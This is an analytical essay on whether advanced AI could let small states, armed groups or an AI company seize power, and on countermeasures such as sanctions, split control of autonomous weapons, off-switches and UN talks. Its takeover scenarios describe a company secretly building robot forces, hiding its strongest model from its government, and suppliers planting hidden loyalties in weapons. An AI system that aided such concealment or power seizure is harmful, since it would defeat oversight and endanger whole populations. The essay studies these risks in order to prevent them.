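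Kokotajlo argued that secrets would not leak 10 or 100 times faster, because spies and disloyal employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to test its own bomb. Kokotajlo gave a 30% or higher chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

One problem with the comparison to Germany is that the German army of 1939 needed fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 could hardly have supplied. Kokotajlo himself soon wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and he offered an improved version.

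He has since made a similar argument in reply to Davidson. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times faster than people do, human engineers who take apart the leader's latest robot will still need months to understand it, and by then it will be obsolete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares technology advancing ten times faster, while people stay the same, to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

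Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, so copying would also become faster. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good the second-best AI would be at the critical moment. Followers could keep up if it were nearly as good as the leader's, but a six-month lead could be decisive if it were far worse.

Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country with a head start of months or years in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he had trouble constructing an example. He first imagined Israel six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, then conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly. The example works only if the small country can stay ahead of rivals with far more computing power.

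### Having AI and using it

An army or economy with a good AI system may not be able to use it well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will take decades to transform most work, even if the systems improve quickly. Organisations have to change how they operate, and they adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity.

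If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a small state with the world's best AI would not become a great power within a few years, because its growth advantage d would stay small and everyone else would have time to copy it. Kokotajlo would reply that sufficiently advanced AI could do the redesigning itself. No existing AI system has shown that it can reorganise a whole economy, so the historical pattern is the better guide for now, but it becomes less reliable as AI does more of the work of adoption.

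An enemy's slow adoption of AI could also give a small actor its best opportunity. Myanmar's rebels used commercial drones better than the army for about a year, although the army could have bought the same drones from the start. A small group with a determined leader doesn't have to follow procurement rules or persuade a large bureaucracy, so it might put a new model to use within weeks. Its enemy would have access to the same AI but not yet be using it. The advantage ends when the enemy adapts, and armies adapt much faster once they are losing.

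### A small state with large datacentres

A rich small state can host a great deal of computing for its size. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirates has money, energy, land and a government that can decide quickly.

However, the chips are American designs that need American export licences, and American companies are due to operate much of the computing. If the Emirates seized the campus, it would have the computers and perhaps copies of the models stored on them, but it could not expect new chips or updates. At the current pace of AI progress, its models would fall behind freely available ones within months unless its own researchers could improve them. A seizure would make sense only if the state could get what it wanted very quickly,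 or if the captured AI could already do research well enough to keep up with the companies that built it.

Such a state would probably gain more by hosting AI legally. If the suppliers approved, it could use the best models to strengthen its army and overtake neighbours that couldn't afford them. That could be enough to win a war against a poor neighbour without strong allies, but the suppliers could stop the state by withdrawing their support.

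### An armed group with open models

An armed group can get useful AI cheaply. According to Vision of Humanity, leading Chinese open models can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much to run as American ones, and people have downloaded one family, Alibaba's Qwen, more than a billion times. No export controls apply to these models, and armed groups can adapt them for military use. In one demonstration, a single operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones.

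With such tools, a group could plan better, translate intercepted messages and attack with more drones than it has pilots. But the government it fights can usually afford more computers to run the same models and more drones for them to control. To gain an advantage, the group would need to be fighting a government that was poor, slow or distracted. Several armed groups have fought such governments, but they would lose their advantage if a richer country supplied the government.

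### An AI company that arms itself in secret

A leading AI company is the only small actor that might already have the best AI in the world. Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that such a company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research before its rivals do and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also have to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined.

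The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Davidson supposed that the company had $1 trillion and nine months before its rivals caught up. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, its factories and machines would have to double in value every month, since nine doublings of $1 trillion make $512 trillion. He expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years. He later added that the company could grow faster if its AI had already been through an intelligence explosion, which made him take the scenario more seriously.

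A company that wanted to seize one country could succeed with far less, such as the secret private robot force that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. At the earlier estimate of $54,000 a year for each soldier replaced, robots equivalent to 4,000 soldiers, or five battalions of 800, would cost $216 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

Secrecy would be much harder. An order for 4,000 humanoid robots would be eight times what all American manufacturers sold in 2025, and building that many would take a factory, suppliers and hundreds of workers who might talk. The company could claim that the robots were for warehouses, which would become more believable as ordinary businesses bought more of them, but it would still have to make them able to fight. Vision of Humanity cites a finding by Stanford researchers that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday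 tasks, so robots on sale today would be useless for a coup. The company might instead build small armed drones, which are easier to make and hide, but drones alone would have trouble holding a capital.

The company would also have to hide its best AI from its own government. Officials who use or test the company's models might notice that it was withholding a much better one, or employees might tell them. If AI did most of the research, fewer employees would know enough to report it. The company would therefore have the best chance of building a force in secret after AI had replaced most of its researchers and robots had become common enough that nobody would question a large order.

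## What other states and safeguards could do to stop a seizure

Even if an actor arms itself in secret, attacking exposes it. Other governments can then send troops, cut off trade or refuse to recognize the new border, and companies can stop supplying the attacker. A small actor is most vulnerable to these responses because the outsiders together may have thousands of times its resources. But outsiders often decide that a seizure isn't worth reversing.

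### Kuwait and Western Sahara

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and controlled it within about two days. By 9 August the UN Security Council had demanded a withdrawal, banned nearly all trade with Iraq and declared the annexation void. Governments also froze Kuwait's foreign investments, worth roughly $100 billion, so Iraq never got them. In December the director of the CIA told Congress that the embargo had stopped 97% of Iraq's exports and more than 90% of its imports, but Iraq still did not withdraw. An American-led coalition of more than 30 countries began bombing on 17 January 1991, and its ground troops drove the Iraqis out in 100 hours at the end of February.

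Conditions for a response to Iraq's seizure of Kuwait were very favourable. The two countries together had about a fifth of the world's known oil, and Saudi Arabia, which had even more, was next door and invited the coalition in. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier but voted to authorise force. Even so, the US Senate approved the war by only 52 votes to 47, so three senators could have defeated it by changing sides.

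Morocco began taking over Western Sahara in late 1975, as Spain was giving up its colony there. The territory, a desert with phosphate mines and rich fishing waters, had about 75,000 inhabitants at the time. An independence movement, the Polisario Front, fought back with Algeria's support, but no coalition formed to remove Morocco, which bought weapons from France and the United States. In the 1980s Morocco built an earth wall about 2,700 kilometres long, with minefields and radar, and most estimates put its garrison at around 100,000 soldiers. Morocco has held most of the territory for half a century. The United States recognised Morocco's claim in 2020, and in October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's plan for limited self-government as the basis for talks.

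Both invaders faced weak local forces. Morocco kept the territory it took because powerful states supported it and no major power thought the territory vital. Even so, it needed more soldiers than the territory had people, mostly to watch an empty frontier. Sensors and armed drones could do much of that watching, so a similar seizure might take far fewer soldiers today.

### When nobody comes

Iraq overran Kuwait quickly but lost it because the coalition could take five months to assemble and then reverse the invasion. Speed helps more if the attacker can make the seizure too hard to reverse before anyone arrives, or if the victim's protector is already leaving. In November 1971, Iran seized three small islands in the Persian Gulf just before Britain's treaties to protect the local rulers ended. Britain did not fight for the islands, and Iran has held them for more than fifty years.

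Armed groups have sometimes held large areas for years before outsiders drove them out. Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. Iraqi forces retook it in July 2017 with American air support, and the group lost its last village in Syria in March 2019. Islamic State's attacks abroad and open ambition to expand gave dozens of governments a reason to join the war against it. A group that stayed inside one poor country and offered to keep its mines running might attract much less attention.

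Outsiders have reversed coups in weak countries, though not reliably. In January 2017, after President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election and refused to leave, troops from a West African regional bloc crossed the border and he went into exile. The bloc threatened to invade Niger after a coup in July 2023, but never did, and it lifted most of its sanctions the following February. Niger has about ten times as many people as the Gambia and a much stronger army. Other countries probably wouldn't invade the United States or China to reverse a coup.

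Robots could make intervention more likely, because governments might send them to defend places for which they would not risk their citizens' lives. A small actor's own machines would make intervention harder, but a great power can usually replace lost equipment more easily than the small actor can.

### Nuclear weapons and preventive attacks

A nuclear threat is most believable when a country's survival is at stake, so it does little to deter the seizure of an island or a mine. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory with about 1,800 inhabitants, in April 1982, correctly assuming that Britain would not use nuclear weapons to get them back. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in June. Countries without nuclear weapons have to rely on an ally's promise to use its own in their defense, and many have no such ally.

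An actor that wanted to conquer a nuclear power would need to prevent almost all retaliation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a lead in AI would be enough, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. If an attack disabled 99% of a country's 400 warheads, the remaining four could still destroy four cities, and a small state attacking that country may have only one city.

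Other countries might also attack before the small actor could use its lead. Patell and Guest argue that America's rivals could be tempted to attack it if they thought powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival, although the researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely such a war is. A small state without nuclear weapons would be much safer to attack. Its datacentres would be as hard to move as a nuclear reactor, and Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single air raid in 1981.

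The small state could promise to stop after taking one oilfield, but other countries would have trouble believing it. Patell and Guest give two reasons for this in the American case. A penalty that restrains a government today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Its leaders may also be replaced, or want more as more becomes possible. But rivals would need less reassurance if they doubted that the AI lead would be decisive or last long.

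A small state that already had nuclear weapons could deter intervention on its own. Even the coalition that freed Kuwait might have hesitated if Iraq could have destroyed a city in response.

### Sanctions and supply cut-offs

Sanctions rarely reverse a seizure without the threat of force. A study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted 40 successes among 115 sanctions campaigns. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1997 that only five of the 40 were real successes, and attributed 18 of the others to military force.

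Refusing to recognise a seizure can reduce what the occupier earns from it, because buyers can't be sure who owns the goods. In 2018 a South African court ruled that a cargo of about 50,000 tonnes of phosphate from Western Sahara belonged to Polisario's government, not the Moroccan exporter. In 2024 the European Union's highest court struck down two trade agreements covering the territory, but Morocco has not left.

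A small state that depends on trade is the most vulnerable to sanctions. An armed group is less vulnerable if it already depends on smuggling, and North Korea has shown that a ruler who accepts a poor population can last for decades under sanctions. Even such groups and rulers usually need outside trading partners.

Companies can cut off some supplies immediately. An actor that depends on a foreign satellite network may lose its communications within hours, as happened to Russian units using Starlink in February 2026. Cloud services, which let customers run software on a company's computers, are nearly as easy to withdraw. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of them for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on them. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

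A ban on selling chips or parts takes longer to work, since the actor keeps what it already has. If a force loses 2% of its drones every day and can't replace them, it still has half of them after about 34 days. HTS took 12 days to reach Damascus, so if a parts embargo had begun on the first day, a similar force losing drones at that rate would still have had 78% of them when it arrived. Supply cut-offs therefore hinder holding territory more than seizing it. They would also have little effect on an armed group that already runs open models.

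A great-power patron could undo most of these measures. It could veto UN sanctions, sell replacement parts, provide satellite links and make intervention dangerous. The small actor would then depend on the patron, as Myanmar's rebels found when China pressed them to give up Lashio. Such a seizure would add to the patron's power as well as the small actor's, so it would be weaker evidence that AI lets small actors dominate on their own.

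### Rules for armed AI

Governments and AI companies could also act in advance to make a seizure harder. Forethought proposes several rules, four of which deal directly with armed AI. Most are meant to stop a faction within a state from turning the state's machines against it.

| Proposal | Condition for a seizure that it makes harder | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread control over several officials | Keeping the force obedient to the plotters | The head of state or the legislature |
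| Buy from several independent suppliers | Keeping the force obedient to the plotters | The defence ministry |
| Build systems that follow the law | Keeping the force obedient to the plotters | Whoever trains the systems, or lawmakers who change the law |
| Oversee weapons development | Defeating the defenders with weapons they lack | A government that stops inspecting |

Forethought suggests two ways to spread control of autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each command a small group of them, so that a general would still have to give orders through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only after several senior people approved the order, and a court might be able to veto it.

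How well joint approval works depends on the voting rule and on who picks the voters. Suppose five officials each have an independent 20% chance of supporting a coup. If all five must agree, they have about a 0.03% chance of approving it. If three are enough, the chance rises to nearly 6%. A president who replaced them with loyalists, each 80% likely to agree, would get unanimous approval about a third of the time and a majority 94% of the time. Requiring all five to agree protects better against a coup, but one missing or disloyal official could prevent the country from defending itself.

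Using several suppliers is meant to limit the damage if one builds in a hidden loyalty. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all rely on the same AI developer, or that developer could compromise every weapon. But if three suppliers each provide a third of the machines, one disloyal supplier still controls a third of the force, and coups have succeeded with much less. The safeguard works better if the other machines would quickly fight back. A small country may also be unable to afford three suppliers.

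Training weapons to obey the law would not stop a legal invasion. Forethought recommends other protections in case the training fails. One is a hard-coded remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI system's judgment. It would help against a coup only if somebody outside the plot controlled the switch, and an enemy who hacked it could switch off the country's defences.

Oversight of weapons development is meant to stop a company or faction from secretly building a robot army. Forethought wants both the executive and the legislature to supervise AI that is very good at military research. It also wants inspectors to consider what a factory could make, since an automated plant for ordinary drones might be able to switch quickly to making weapons.

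None of these rules would bind a foreign government or an armed group. They could make it harder for such an actor to hijack another state's machines, and oversight could stop a company from supplying it with weapons. But an armed group that builds its own drones can ignore all four. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that they would still help because some people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. This seems plausible for an ambitious general, but less so for a state that has spent years planning to invade its neighbour.

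### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Forethought also recommends that contracts between AI companies and governments limit how the AI can be used, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. But in 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted a supplier over such limits.

According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the US defense department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and insisted that September on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After the talks collapsed, the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It made the designation under two laws, so the dispute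 went to two courts.

In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic because it violated the company's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block authorised military work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

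On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the Trump administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). There was no sign of a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, though it does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

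Anthropic and the department describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic would not let Claude be used to manage battles or develop weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces his remarks, also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. If Anthropic's account is right, the remaining limits were much narrower than Michael suggested.

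The department reasonably argues that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how a country fights. Anthropic can reply that "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law hardly restricts autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A fully autonomous weapon could obey the law and so meet the department's demand.

Anthropic's refusal cannot prevent the United States from building such weapons, since the department can buy AI from other companies. A small state might have fewer sellers, but it could use open models. The court case also shows a problem with relying on suppliers. A company that can stop its model from carrying out an illegal order can probably also block a legal one, and an army has good reason to worry about that during a war.

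### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At its latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on actual rules. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

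The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections forced organisers to cancel several meetings. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that most countries, 163 in all, had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It also reports that government experts will now draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, so the conference postponed that decision.

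The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the others. A ban on targeting people would make it harder to control an occupied population legally, but an invader could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and aircraft.

A treaty would directly bind only the states that joined it. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A ban could slow this spread by reducing the number of factories that make such weapons and dealers who sell them. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines had a similar effect after 1997, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But armed groups kept making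 their own mines, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia announced that they were leaving the treaty. Targeting software would be much harder to control than mines because people can copy it or adapt it from civilian programs.

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They require every side to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, but they don't set a minimum number of people an army must use. The UN Charter prohibits conquest, but that didn't stop Iraq from invading Kuwait or Russia from invading Ukraine.

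### Restricting AI or sharing it

Governments and companies can make armed groups less likely to get the most dangerous AI by restricting it, but this gives the few people who still have it power over everyone else. Sharing it widely would help more people resist a coup, but would also let more people start a war or carry out a massacre.

Suppose each organisation with access to a dangerous AI capability has an independent 1% chance of using it for an attack in a given year. The yearly risk of at least one attack is 1% with one organisation, almost 10% with ten, and over 99% with 500. The risk is lowest with one organisation, but if it tries to seize power, nobody else has equally good AI to stop it. If there are ten, the other nine might stop it. Ten officials who all answer to the same president would count as one organisation here, because the president could order them to act together.

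Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups instead of releasing them to everyone or leaving them with one person. It would keep military research AI away from the public and have several government bodies oversee it. The people who protect critical computer systems would get powerful hacking tools first, so they could fix as many weaknesses as possible before others could exploit them. Forethought would widely share most AI that helps with strategy and planning, because one person with a monopoly on good advice could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Giving nobody access would also be risky unless the barriers worked perfectly, since the first person to get around them would be the only one with the AI.

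This compromise requires somebody to choose the trusted groups, and whoever chooses them has power over who gets help. If the United States and its companies chose, they might protect a friendly country from an armed neighbour and leave another country without help.

Restriction also works only for a while. If open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, withholding a capability mostly gives defenders a few more months. That time is of almost no use unless armies and companies use it to fix their systems.

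To stop armed groups, governments may do better to control explosives, drone parts and large weapons factories than to restrict general-purpose AI. An armed group can copy a model for almost nothing, but it has to buy, move and store every drone, and each step gives the authorities a chance to find it. Controls on weapons parts would also leave ordinary people free to use AI. These controls would do little to stop a faction whose government already owns the weapons. In that case, the better protection is to make sure that no single person can command or disable all of them.
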